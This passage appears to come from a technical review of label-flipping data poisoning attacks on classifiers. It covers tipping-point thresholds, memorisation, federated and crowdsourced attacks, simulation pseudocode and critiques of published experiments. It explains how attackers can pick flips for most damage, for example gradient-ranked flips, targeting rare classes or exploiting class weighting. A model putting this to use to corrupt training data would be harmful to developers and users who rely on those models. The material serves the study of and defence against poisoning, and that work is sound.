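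Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that random flips of this kind are the only ones that leave the ideal prediction unchanged for every possible dataset. Any attack that favours one class will change predictions on inputs that are close enough to a tie. If no input is ambiguous, the ideal prediction stays the same as long as the correct label remains the most common one for every class. Flips toward a single class meet this weaker condition if they change less than half of each class's labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) assumes this condition, which is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker who controls more than half of one class's labels can break it.

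Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derived the same two limits: 90% for random flips among ten classes and 50% when each class flips to one other class. Their formula for ambiguous inputs is less general than the one above because it assumes that every class receives labels from all the others at the same rate, which is not true when one target receives all the flips.

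Their experiments agree with the limits fairly well. On artificial data with two features, a small neural network reached its tipping point with 50% of labels flipped when each class's wrong labels all went to one other class. On CIFAR-10, they combined a larger network with CleanLab, a method that removes suspect examples. When each class's wrong labels all went to one similar class, raising the share of flipped labels from 40% to 60% cut accuracy from 83.4% to 21.7%. When the wrong labels went to five similar classes, accuracy was still 81.7% with 60% of labels flipped. The limits may also help explain why Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that neural networks appear robust to simple label flipping.

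### When there is too little data

The derivation assumes unlimited data, so that the share of flipped labels is the same around every input. In a real training set, some dogs will have more mislabelled neighbours than others by chance. For example, a classifier might take a majority vote among the labels of the most similar training photographs. If the attacker has flipped 40% of the dogs to "cat" at random, and all the neighbours of each test dog are really dogs, a vote among 99 neighbours goes to "cat" for about 2% of test dogs. With nine neighbours the figure is 27%, and with one it is 40%. An ideal learner would classify all of these test dogs correctly if they were unambiguous.

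Zhu and colleagues describe this loss of information with a quantity that they call relative signal strength. It compares the lead of the top class over each rival under the flipped labels with its lead under the correct ones, and takes the smallest ratio. For an unambiguous dog, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-q)-q}{1-0}=1-2q$$

or 0.2 when $q$ is 40%. Their upper bound on the extra errors is proportional to one over this ratio and to one over the square root of the number of examples. To keep the same bound as with correct labels, the developer would need 25 times as much data at 40% and 625 times as much at 48%. Flips can therefore do harm well before the tie point.

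Learning the probabilities themselves may be harder still. De Juan and colleagues cite a worst-case result in which the error at a single point shrinks only as

$$n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of input features, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the probabilities vary between inputs. With $\alpha=1$ and only ten features, the developer would need 4,096 times as much data to halve the error. A classifier only has to find the most probable class, however, so it can predict well with poor probabilities.

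### When the network memorises the wrong labels

Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the CIFAR-10 training dogs as cats and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set. The network then classified about 30% of the test dogs as cats, while its predictions for other classes were largely unaffected. An ideal learner would still have classified a dog as a dog whenever its cat probability was below 0.4 times its dog probability.

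In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal gave the network only two labels, "animal" and "object", and changed the labels of 30% of the cats, or 3% of the training set, to "object". The network misclassified about 30% of the test cats but few other animals, although the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. It behaved as if it chose each cat's label at random, in proportion to the label frequencies among the training cats, instead of always choosing the most frequent label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this for the classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. They conjecture that it also holds for neural networks, and their experiments support this.

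If a network memorises flipped labels and reproduces the flipped fraction exactly in its predictions, spreading or concentrating the flips changes which images are misclassified but not how many. Spreading 2,500 flips over nine classes would make the network label 5.6% of the 9,000 non-target test images as cats, or 500 images. Concentrating the same flips on dogs would make it label 50% of the 1,000 test dogs as cats, which is also 500. With fewer than 2,500 flips on dogs, the attack causes more errors in a network that memorises than in an ideal learner with unambiguous images. With more than 2,500, it causes fewer, because the ideal learner would misclassify every dog.

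Memorisation depends on how the developer trains the model, including how many times training repeats each wrong label. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of a ResNet-50, a common image network, on randomly flipped labels, it lost accuracy steadily. A linear classifier on features from an already trained network was much more robust. It reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on human labels, 40% of which were wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that those labels favoured the wrong class for at most 4% of images. The ideal-learner theory thus seems to describe such classifiers better than networks trained from scratch, although the errors in the human labels were honest mistakes rather than flips toward one target.

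### When the model is too simple

The derivation also assumes that the model can change its prediction for one kind of input without affecting others. A linear classifier cannot do this, because it separates two classes with a single flat boundary. If flipped labels in one region tilt the boundary, predictions change elsewhere too. Patrini and colleagues note that even mild random flipping can make linear models little better than guessing. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) proves that there are datasets, constructed as worst cases, on which the best linear separator for the noisy labels classifies at most half of the clean examples correctly. Zhu and colleagues' linear model on raw CIFAR pixels, however, was robust to random flips, though its accuracy was poor from the start.

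Flips can also lead the developer to choose a worse model. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform random flips guarantee that the best model in any given set will still score best on noisy labels. In one example, 42% of the labels in each class were flipped to a paired class, and the decision tree that scored best on the noisy validation data was 18% less accurate on clean data than the best available tree. A developer who takes validation data from the same poisoned source therefore risks choosing a model that suits the attacker.

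A weak model may also find more images ambiguous, which gives the attacker more predictions that are easy to change. In Tolpegin and colleagues' federated experiment, recall for dogs fell to zero with about 40% of dog labels flipped. Under the rule for a single source class, flipping at that rate causes a dog to be classified as a cat if its cat probability is more than a fifth of its dog probability. Their clean model already classified 20% of dogs as cats, so many others were probably within that range. But recall fell further than the rule would suggest, since at least some dogs should have been clear. The rule's derivation does not cover federated training, which may explain part of the difference.

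### When the attacker chooses which examples to flip

An attacker who can see the inputs can choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. The rule for a single source class still applies to an ideal learner, but $q$ becomes the share of flipped labels among inputs like $x$ rather than in the whole class. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 training dogs are on striped rugs. If the attacker relabels 600 of those as cats, $q$ is 60% for dogs on striped rugs and zero for other dogs, so the model learns to classify dogs on striped rugs as cats. The same 600 flips scattered over all the dogs would give a $q$ of 12%, too low to change the prediction for an image that is clearly a dog.

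Oyen and colleagues argue that flips do the most damage when they change the labels of examples far from the boundary between classes to the most likely wrong class. Examples near the boundary are already uncertain, but flips deep inside a class can create a new boundary there. In their artificial data with two features, flipping only 10% or 20% of labels this way lowered accuracy significantly. In data with five features, the advantage of such flips seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

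Their results on CIFAR-10 are less clear, partly because the flips there followed visual similarity instead of this worst-case rule. With 40% of labels flipped and one possible wrong class, CleanLab reached 82.5% accuracy when the flips depended on the image and 83.4% when they depended only on the class. With symmetric cross-entropy, accuracy was higher when the flips depended on the image, at 74.7% against 57.4%. Wu found that in reward models the flips on the closest comparisons did the most damage, so distance from the boundary does not reliably predict damage in every setting.

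An attacker who can see the model can instead calculate each flip's effect from the gradient. In softmax regression, a flip adds a multiple of $x$ to the step for the new class's weights and subtracts the same amount from the step for the true class's weights. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker ranks the examples he controls by how strongly this change opposes the honest training step, then flips the highest-ranked ones. They prove this is the best choice for a single step, though not necessarily over a whole training run. In their experiments, this attack reduced accuracy more than random flips with a similar budget. The method can also steer training toward parameters chosen in advance, such as those of a model biased toward cats, but they focus on reducing overall accuracy.

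## How is the attack simulated in an experiment?

To simulate the attack, an experimenter takes a dataset with trusted labels, changes some of them by a fixed rule, trains a model on the result, and compares it with a model trained on the original labels. The procedure takes only a few lines of code, but two experiments that both report flipping "10%" can differ twentyfold in the number of wrong labels.

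### The procedure

```
split the data into training, validation and test sets
for each seed:
    new_labels = copy of the training labels
    chosen = m examples drawn at random from the eligible ones
    for each example i in chosen:
        new_labels[i] = flip(labels[i])
    attacked_model = train(training images, new_labels)
    clean_model    = train(training images, labels)
    test both models on untouched images with correct labels
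report the mean and the spread over the seeds
```

A seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines which labels the experimenter flips, the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. The type of attack depends on which examples are eligible for flipping and what `flip` returns.

| Attack | Eligible examples | New label |
|---|---|---|
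| All classes to one | Every image not labelled "cat" | Cat |
| One class to another | Every image labelled "dog" | Cat |
| Random wrong class | Every image | One of the nine other classes, each equally likely |

This version draws the flips once and keeps them throughout training. To test a backdoor, the experimenter would choose the flips with a method such as FLIP and add the trigger to the test images when measuring attack success.

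In federated learning, the experimenter usually chooses which participants are malicious rather than which individual examples to relabel. *GShield* (2025) uses the same rule as Tolpegin and colleagues, in which each malicious participant relabels all its source-class examples and then trains on the altered data for a fixed number of epochs.

### What 10% means on CIFAR-10

Suppose an experimenter draws 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random and labels them all "cat". About 500 of these 5,000 images are already cats, so only about 4,500 labels change, which is 9% of the training set or 10% of the non-cats. The number of "cat" labels rises from 5,000 to about 9,500, and about 47% of those are wrong.

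He also changes about 4,500 labels if he gives each of the 5,000 images a class drawn at random from all ten, because one image in ten receives its own class again. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. If an experimenter redraws each label with probability $p$ from $C$ classes, the share that actually changes is

$$\eta=\frac{(C-1)\,p}{C}$$

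If random labels are drawn from all classes, some redrawn labels stay the same. With ten classes this affects only about a tenth of them, but with two classes it affects half, so a spam filter trained with "40% random labels" would have 20% wrong labels. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) and *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) point out that some experiments draw from all classes, while others exclude the original class.

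Both procedures change the same number of labels. Relabelling to "cat" moves about 500 examples from each of the other nine classes into "cat", whereas random redrawing moves about 450 examples out of each class and about 450 into it, so the class totals barely change.

The next table shows how many labels change under different meanings of "10%". It assumes that federated participants hold equal amounts of data, with the same number of examples from each class.

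| 10% of | What happens to them | Labels changed | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | Each gets a wrong label | 5,000 | 10% |
| All images | Each gets the label "cat" | About 4,500 | 9% |
| Non-cats | Each gets the label "cat" | 4,500 | 9% |
| Dogs | Each gets the label "cat" | 500 | 1% |
| Participants | Each relabels all its dogs as cats | 500 | 1% |
| Participants | Each relabels half its dogs as cats | 250 | 0.5% |

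Federated experiments usually report the share of participants who are malicious, which can be much larger than the share of labels that are wrong. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, made between 2% and 20% of 50 participants malicious, and each of them flipped every eligible label. Feng and colleagues had up to nine of ten participants relabel all their handwritten 7s as 4s. With nine doing so, about 90% of the 7s had the wrong label, but only about 9% of all the digits did. In *AntiFLipper* (2025), 40% of participants swapped the classes in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on), so all their labels were wrong. If participants had equal amounts of data, 40% of all labels were wrong. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats, 40% of participants were also malicious, but they changed only about 4% of all labels.

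Some simulations set two numbers. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026), which studies image generators, uses the share of participants who are adversarial, $\alpha$, and the probability that each of them flips a source-class label, $p$. If participants hold equal amounts of data and the classes are balanced, the share of source labels flipped is $\alpha p$. For example, if 40% of participants each flip half their source labels, 20% of all source labels change, and one in six images labelled as the target class comes from the source class.

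The share of malicious participants is an even less reliable measure of how many labels were flipped when the data are unevenly distributed. Hallaji and colleagues gave their participants different mixes of classes, so a malicious participant might hold many of the source-class images or almost none. The experimenter should therefore count the labels that changed.

### Exact counts and coin tosses

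The pseudocode flips exactly $m$ labels. Other experiments decide at random whether to flip each label, so the number of flips varies. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), for example, changes each label with probability $\eta$ to a wrong class chosen at random. The variation hardly matters on a large dataset. With 50,000 images and a probability of 10%, the average is 5,000 flips with a standard deviation of about 67. In a class with 182 examples, a 26% probability gives an average of about 48 flips with a standard deviation of 6, and that variation could noticeably change the result.

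The same paper also simulates more realistic errors by training a reference classifier and choosing wrong labels according to its confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class. The weight of a wrong class $b$ for an image of class $a$ is $\exp(T_{ab})$, where $T_{ab}$ is the entry in that table, so the results depend heavily on whether the entries are rates or counts. With rates, a class that the model confuses with the true one 20% of the time receives only 1.22 times as many flips as one it never confuses. With counts, almost all the flips go to the class most often confused with the true one.

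### Replacing labels or adding examples

Lu and colleagues add mislabelled images to an intact training set instead of replacing correct labels, because they consider this more realistic than having an attacker break into the database. An addition equal to 3% of the original set makes up 2.9% of the enlarged set, so the percentage hardly changes. But if the added images are copies of training images, the attack is weaker than replacing the labels, because the model trains on each image once with the right label and once with the wrong one.

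Their flipping rule is also flawed because it changes a digit's label $y$ to $10-y$, which leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, a class that doesn't exist. The rule $9-y$ would change every digit to a different valid class. If their code follows the rule as written, about a fifth of the intended flips fail. Their finding that neural networks are robust to simple label flipping therefore comes from an unusually weak test. The rule also doesn't push the model toward any single class.

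Lu and colleagues also show why experiments need to report the size of the training set along with the percentage poisoned. They tested two attacks that craft poisoned examples, keeping the poisoned share at 3%. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew. An experimenter who trains on a small sample to save time may therefore overstate how much the attack would harm a model trained on the full dataset.

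### Clean or poisoned validation data

Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving. In the pseudocode, the experimenter splits the data before flipping any labels, so the validation labels stay correct. Flipping first would put wrong labels in the validation set too.

Flipped labels in the validation set can reverse the choice between two models, as *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* describes. Suppose the attacker has relabelled 40% of dogs as cats in both the training and validation sets, and the flips are independent of the models' mistakes. One model classifies 96% of dogs correctly and the rest as horses. Another classifies 95% correctly and the rest as cats.

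| Model | Score on dogs, correct labels | Score on dogs, poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes some dogs for horses | 96% | 57.6% |
| Mistakes some dogs for cats | 95% | 59.0% |

The second model scores higher on the poisoned labels because some of its mistakes match the attacker's, so early stopping could keep it.

Early stopping on clean validation data may make the attack look too weak, since training can end before the network memorises the wrong labels. Depending on the attacker, the victim may not have such data. A developer could get it by paying experts to label a small validation set, but not by using labels from the same crowd workers. Experimenters can avoid the issue by fixing the length of training. Dey and Islam trained every model for 200 epochs with the same settings, so that any difference between models came from the data.

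### The comparisons a study needs

A study should first train a model on the original labels with the same settings to measure the clean accuracy and the clean-model floor, which is the attack success rate without flipped labels. In *SyntheticPop* (2025), a study of attacks on speaker verification, flipping 20% of the training labels gave an attack success rate of 60.96%. The paper discounts this figure because the model trained without flips performed about as badly.

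The study also needs a control that flips the same number of labels to random wrong classes, to show whether the direction of the flips matters. If 4,500 flips toward "cat" do more harm than 4,500 random flips, the direction probably explains the difference. For an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the control should also flip only dog labels. Otherwise the attack removes far more dog labels than the control does, and the experimenter can't tell whether the harm comes from the missing dog labels or the extra cat labels. If the attacker uses optimisation to choose which dogs to relabel, the control should pick the same number of dogs at random and label them "cat", to show whether the choice of dogs matters.

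The study should also give results for each class, since other averages can hide the damage as well as overall accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, did not drop significantly even when 90% of participants relabelled 7s as 4s. Averaging the F1 scores of the individual classes doesn't solve the problem. If an otherwise perfect model classified every dog as a cat, the average F1 score on a balanced ten-class test would still be about 87%. That average would also fall if the errors were spread over all classes, so it doesn't show which classes were affected. Hallaji and colleagues report accuracy on the attacked class, which is better, but only a full confusion matrix would show which classes the model chose instead.

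Finally, the experimenter should repeat the experiment with several seeds, using the same seeds for the clean and attacked models. Using separate seeds for the flips and for training lets the experimenter tell whether results vary because some sets of flips are more harmful or because training itself varies.

### Three published set-ups

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped labels at random in two datasets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) relabelled trucks as cars in a dataset of traffic sounds. Dey and Islam's label-only backdoor is a third example.

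| | Khan and Abusaqer | Dahme | Dey and Islam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Random wrong class | Truck to car | Chosen by FLIP |
| Flipped fraction | 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images | 0.5%, 1% and 2% of about 9,600 clips | 3% of 50,000 training images |
| Clean model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean-model floor | Not needed, as there is no target class | About 0% | Measured separately for pairs of classes |
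| Results by class | None for label flipping | Attack success on trucks | Attack success on the source class |
| Repetition | One fixed seed | Three seeds, with a 95% interval | Three training seeds, with a standard deviation |

Khan and Abusaqer clearly describe their flipping rule, which excludes the true class from the random draw. But they ran each experiment only once and tested on 2,000 images. At 94% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is about half a percentage point, so a single run cannot establish the smallest drops they report. They also infer from the average F1 score that the damage was broad, but that score cannot show this.

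Dahme reports the number of flipped labels as both a percentage and a count, and the two don't match. The abstract describes the percentage as a share of the truck recordings, but 0.5% of the roughly 182 training trucks would be one recording. The attack flipped 48, which is 0.5% of all the clips and about 26% of the training trucks. The total used for the percentage also seems to include test clips. If the other classes were divided like the trucks, the 48 flips were about 0.7% of the training set. At the 2% level, the paper lists 192 flips, which is more than the number of training trucks. Comparing the labels before and after the flip would have caught this.

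The attack succeeded on 95.7% of trucks with 48 flips, with an interval from 88.4% to 100%. Three runs with 36, 38 and 38 successes out of 39 test trucks would give these figures, so a single recording changes a run's result by 2.6 points. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks are only 2.7% of the clips, but if the clean model had recognised most of them, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Either the clean model already mistook many trucks for something other than cars, or it did worse than the poisoned model on other classes. The clean model's results for each class would settle this. Dahme also has no control with random flips.

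Dey and Islam's reporting is the most complete of the three. For dog to cat, attack success without a defence was 94.67%, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The seeds varied the training but not the flipped labels, so the standard deviation does not measure how much the result would change if FLIP were run again. Jha and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs and gave standard errors. With ten runs, a standard error is about a third of the standard deviation, so a reader who compared the two papers' error bars directly would overestimate the precision of FLIP's original results.

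### What the simulation leaves out

Experiments usually simulate the attack by changing the final labels directly, without simulating the process that produced them. Under the three-worker majority vote described earlier, colluders must make up nearly 20% of the workforce to flip 10% of the final labels. An experiment that flips 10% of the labels directly therefore represents collusion by nearly twice that percentage of workers.

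The simulation also leaves out quality checks. Developers can mix in images whose labels they already know and dismiss workers who get them wrong. Suppose that 5% of a worker's images are checks and one image in ten shows a dog. Among 1,000 images, about five will be checks that show dogs. A worker who labels every dog as a cat fails all five, while one who flips only half of them fails two or three and may pass for careless.

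Flipping randomly chosen labels simulates an attacker who can reach every part of the dataset equally. A real crowdsourcing worker receives images in batches, and if similar images arrive together, his flips will be concentrated among them. Choosing labels by optimisation may select ones that the attacker can't reach. Jha and colleagues present crowdsourcing as a setting for FLIP, but FLIP selects the highest-scoring images from the whole training set. Dishonest workers could flip those labels only if they received the selected images and outvoted any honest workers who saw them.

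Most simulations also treat the original labels as correct. In practice, honest workers make mistakes, often between the same similar classes that the attacker wants to confuse. If they have labelled 5% of dogs as cats, the attacker needs to flip only 47.4% of the dogs still labelled correctly to make the two labels equally common among dogs, compared with 50% if there were no mistakes. Some flips will also correct mistakes, because a few images labelled "dog" are really cats.

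## How do the flipped fraction and the choice of classes change the harm?

Flipping more labels usually does more harm, but the share flipped across the whole training set is a poor guide to how much. A model can lose less than one point of accuracy when 20% of its labels are wrong at random, while an attacker could wipe out a rare class by flipping about 1% of the labels. The harm depends most on the share of wrong labels among examples similar to the one the model has to classify.

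### Random flips

In their experiment with random flips, Khan and Abusaqer trained three classical models on 8,000 images of either digits or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The first, logistic regression, is the softmax regression described earlier. The second, a linear support vector machine (SVM), also separates classes with flat boundaries. The third, a random forest, combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

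| Images and model | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

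An ideal learner would have lost no accuracy, since it can tolerate random flips among ten classes until 90% of the labels are flipped. The losses therefore come from the models and the limited data. Logistic regression has 7,850 parameters here, nearly one for each training image, so it can fit some of the wrong labels. Each tree in the forest can fit them too, but the trees learn from different random samples of the data, and combining 100 of them probably cancels many of the errors.

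The harm did not grow in proportion to the flips. On clothing, the linear SVM lost 5.15 points to the first 400 flips and only 0.85 more when the number rose to 1,600. The forest lost less on clothing with 1,600 flips than with 400, almost certainly by chance, since each figure comes from a single run. The gap between 7.05 and 0.75 points on digits is too large to be chance.

Random forests don't always resist flipped labels. Bhargava and Stamp compared ten models, including four deep networks, on 8,054 malicious programs from seven families in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), and found the random forest the least robust. Its accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels in each family were wrong. The SVM's accuracy hardly changed up to that point and collapsed only after 70%. A simple neural network, the multilayer perceptron,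 did slightly better than the SVM, while two convolutional networks (the kind usually used for images) were fragile.

For random flips among seven classes, an ideal learner's limit is six sevenths, or 86%, so the SVM came fairly close to it. The comparison between neural networks is less informative because the perceptron received statistics about each program's instructions, while the convolutional networks received the instructions arranged as an image. Either the model or the input could explain the difference. The paper places the flips in the test set in its introduction but in the training data later. The training data is more likely, because wrong test labels would have lowered the measured accuracy of every good model, including the SVM.

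For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the damage from random flips depends heavily on when training stops. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, with between 20% and 80% of the labels wrong. At the end of training, its accuracy was within five points of the share of labels that were still correct, roughly as Nakkiran and Bansal's results on memorisation would predict. With 20% of labels flipped, the final accuracy was 82.6%. With 60% flipped, it was 41.4%, although the network had reached 69.8% at its best epoch.

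### Forty-eight trucks relabelled as cars

Flipping labels toward one class can do more harm with fewer flips. In Dahme's experiment, relabelling 48 trucks as cars gave 95.7% attack success with no change in overall accuracy. Those flips were 0.5% of all the recordings but 26% of the roughly 182 training trucks. The theory concerns the share of trucks flipped, and 26% is well below the 50% at which an ideal learner stops recognising a clear truck.

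With $q=26\%$, the rule for a single source class predicts a switch from truck to car where

$$0.47\,P(\text{truck}|x)<P(\text{car}|x)$$

If a recording can only be a truck or a car, a borderline case is one whose true probability of being a truck is below 68%. A network that memorised the labels and reproduced them in proportion would classify about 26% of trucks as cars. For either account to explain a rate of 95.7%, nearly every test truck would have to sound like a borderline case.

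Class weighting could change the threshold. Developers often multiply the loss on rare classes by a larger weight so that the model does not ignore them. If source labels have weight $w_s$ and target labels $w_t$, the two balance for a clear source example when

$$q=\frac{w_s}{w_s+w_t}$$

The dataset has about 31 cars for every truck. Weighting the loss to correct this imbalance would raise the threshold from 50% to 97% and make the reported result even harder to explain. Dahme describes an ordinary cross-entropy loss and mentions no weights, so 50% is the right threshold for comparison.

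The method of counting doesn't explain the result either, because Dahme uses the usual attack success rate. There seem to be only 39 test trucks, but the lower bound of the interval is 88.4%, far above 26%.

A simpler explanation is that the clean model already classified most trucks as cars. Dahme reports that it did so at a rate of "≈0%", with no count or interval, but other results fit poorly with that figure. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84.4%, and the clean model scored only 87.6%. If it classified every car correctly, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. Attack success also hardly changed with the number of flips. It was 95.7% with 48 flips, 94.9% with 96 and 95.7% with a nominal 192. Since 192 is more than the number of training trucks, the last run may have had no truck labels, in which case flipping 48 labels had as much effect as removing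 them all.

In a second experiment, Dahme also added a visible patch to the relabelled recordings' spectrograms, the images of sound that the model receives. The model then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the patch. Dahme infers that the patch is redundant when the class is small, because too few correctly labelled trucks (about 134 here) remain for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. But the training set probably contained only about 154 bicycles, so if 134 examples are too few, the clean model should have struggled with bicycles too. Both experiments' results would also make sense if the clean model already classified most trucks as cars.

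Some models collapse well before the ideal threshold. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a small quantum classifier that separates network attacks from normal traffic. Flipping 56 or 113 of the 1,134 attack labels (5% or 10%) had no measurable success, and the model still detected every attack in the test set. Somewhere between 10% and 15%, all five training runs collapsed to nearly the same degraded solution, with accuracies within 0.8 points of each other. Without flips, accuracy varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points. So a limited model can fail suddenly at a fraction that would be harmless under the ideal-learner rule, and Dahme's result could be a real case of this.

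### When a rare class disappears

Whatever happened to the trucks, overall accuracy can hide the loss of a rare class. Dahme gives a general bound:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy}\le\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the share of examples that belong to the attacked class, or 2.7% for trucks. The loss is smaller if the clean model already missed some of them.

The bound depends on two conditions. The first is that $\beta$ must be the class's share of the test set. Dahme defines it as the class's share of the training examples, which gives the same answer only if both sets have the same mix of classes. In a test set with equal numbers of all six kinds of vehicle, misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by 16.7 percentage points.

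The bound also assumes that the attack leaves predictions for every other class unchanged. Dahme says the bound holds for any model and any attack, but flips can cause errors on buses that sound like trucks, or degrade a weak model across all classes. In the run with a nominal 192 flips, accuracy fell 1.2 points below the clean level, although attack success was the same as with 48 flips. If that drop was not due to chance, it came from errors on other classes.

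A small drop in accuracy can still be detectable. If the 39 test trucks are about 15% of all trucks and the other classes were split in the same way, the test set has about 1,440 recordings. An accuracy of 87.6% then has a standard error of 0.9 points, so a loss of 2.6 points is nearly three standard errors. With 100,000 test recordings, the standard error would be 0.1 points and the same loss would be obvious. Dahme argues that variation between training runs would hide the loss, but does not report that variation for overall accuracy.

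The number of flips an attack needs also depends on how rare the class is. Relabelling half the training trucks as cars takes 91 flips, or about 1.4% of the training set, while relabelling half the training cars as trucks takes about 2,800. With class weights that make up for the imbalance, each car relabelled as a truck would count 31 times as much as a correctly labelled car, so the threshold for clear cars would fall to about 3%, or 180 flips. The threshold for trucks would rise to 97%, or 177 flips. A developer who uses weights to protect a rare class therefore makes it easier for an attacker to push examples of a common class into the rare one.

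A rare source class can make a backdoor attack less effective. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested backdoors with triggers in models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. In attacks meant to make the model label other classes as road, the success rate was 94% for cars but only 1% for trains, which the paper attributes to the small number of trains in the dataset. The result for trucks was probably different because that attack only required mislabeling a large share of them, which is easy when there are few. A model needs enough examples containing a trigger to learn it, and a rare class may have too few.

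### Similar and dissimilar classes

Attackers may do best with classes that the model already confuses, because it then scores the two classes almost equally on more of the examples. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that choose the target class in this way. In one, a participant uses the shared model to extract features from his own data, computes the centre of each class, and relabels the source examples as the class with the nearest centre. Another attack picks the label that produces the smallest gradient. By the formula for one flipped label, this favours a wrong class to which the model already assigns a high probability.

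Tolpegin and colleagues tested the idea in federated learning with three pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three from Fashion-MNIST. They chose pairs that the clean model confused often, sometimes or rarely. The table shows how many of 1,000 test examples the clean model already assigned to the target class, and how many points of source-class recall the attack removed. Initial recall is approximated from runs in which all participants in the last round were honest. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the loss as a share of initial recall.

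| Source to target | Clean errors per 1,000 | Initial recall | Points lost, 30% malicious | Points lost, 50% malicious | Share lost, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | 16 | 82% | 48.3 | 70.5 | 86% |
| Car to truck | 56 | 89% | 36.3 | 54.7 | 61% |
| Dog to cat | 200 | 73% | 49.5 | 69.2 | 95% |
| Trousers to dress | 18 | 96% | 40.3 | 42.0 | 44% |
| Coat to shirt | 51 | 90% | 28.7 | 58.9 | 66% |
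| Shirt to T-shirt | 118 | 73% | 19.9 | 43.4 | 59% |

Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that the clean model's confusion does not necessarily predict the harm, since aeroplanes often lost more points of recall than dogs. But aeroplanes started with higher recall, and dogs lost a larger share of their initial recall when 30% or 50% of participants were malicious. These relative losses fit the theory better, but similarity between classes is still not a reliable guide to the harm. Cars resisted better than aeroplanes although the clean model confused them with the target more often, and coats lost a larger share than shirts.

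The similarity of the two classes may affect how gradually the harm grows more than how large it finally gets. For trousers relabelled as dresses, the loss was 2.4 points with 20% of participants malicious and jumped to 40.3 points with 30%. For shirts relabelled as T-shirts, it rose more gradually, from 9.8 points at 20% to 19.9 at 30% and 39.0 at 40%. The ideal-learner rule predicts this sort of difference. When the classes are distinct, almost no examples switch class until most of them switch together. Similar classes have examples at every distance from a tie between the two labels, so the switch is more gradual. However, six pairs are too few to establish the pattern, and the jump for trousers came earlier than the 50% that the rule predicts.

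Part of the irregularity comes from federated training, in which the server picked five of the 50 participants each round. With 10% malicious overall, a round with one malicious participant had wrong labels on about 20% of the source class, and a round with none had no wrong labels. About 42% of runs should end with at least one malicious participant in the last round. In those runs, final recall averaged 57.5% for dogs and 51.5% for coats, compared with 73.1% and 89.6% in the other runs. When malicious participants took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, the model recovered. The share of malicious participants near the end of a run therefore predicts the harm better than their share over the whole run.

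The attack affected the two chosen classes almost entirely. With 10% of participants malicious, recall for the source class fell by between 2.2 and 10.0 points. Recall for the target class rose by up to 3.0 points, because a model that predicts "cat" more often also labels more real cats correctly. For the other eight classes, the changes in recall added up to no more than 0.34 points. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) later compared seven kinds of model while varying the share of malicious participants and the share of labels flipped, but left attacks on a single class to future work.

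Image generators respond differently to similarity because they don't have to choose one class. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* analyses generators that produce an image for a requested label. Let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the true distributions of source and target images, and let $\beta$ now be the share of images labelled as the target that really come from the source. The generator then learns the mixture

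$$\tilde P_t=(1-\beta)P_t+\beta P_s$$

For small $\beta$, the distance between the source and what the generator produces for the target shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. The change in the target itself, which a defender might look for, grows only with $\beta^2$. Using the chi-squared distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ,

$$\chi^2(\tilde P_t\,\|\,P_t)=\beta^2\,\chi^2(P_s\,\|\,P_t)$$

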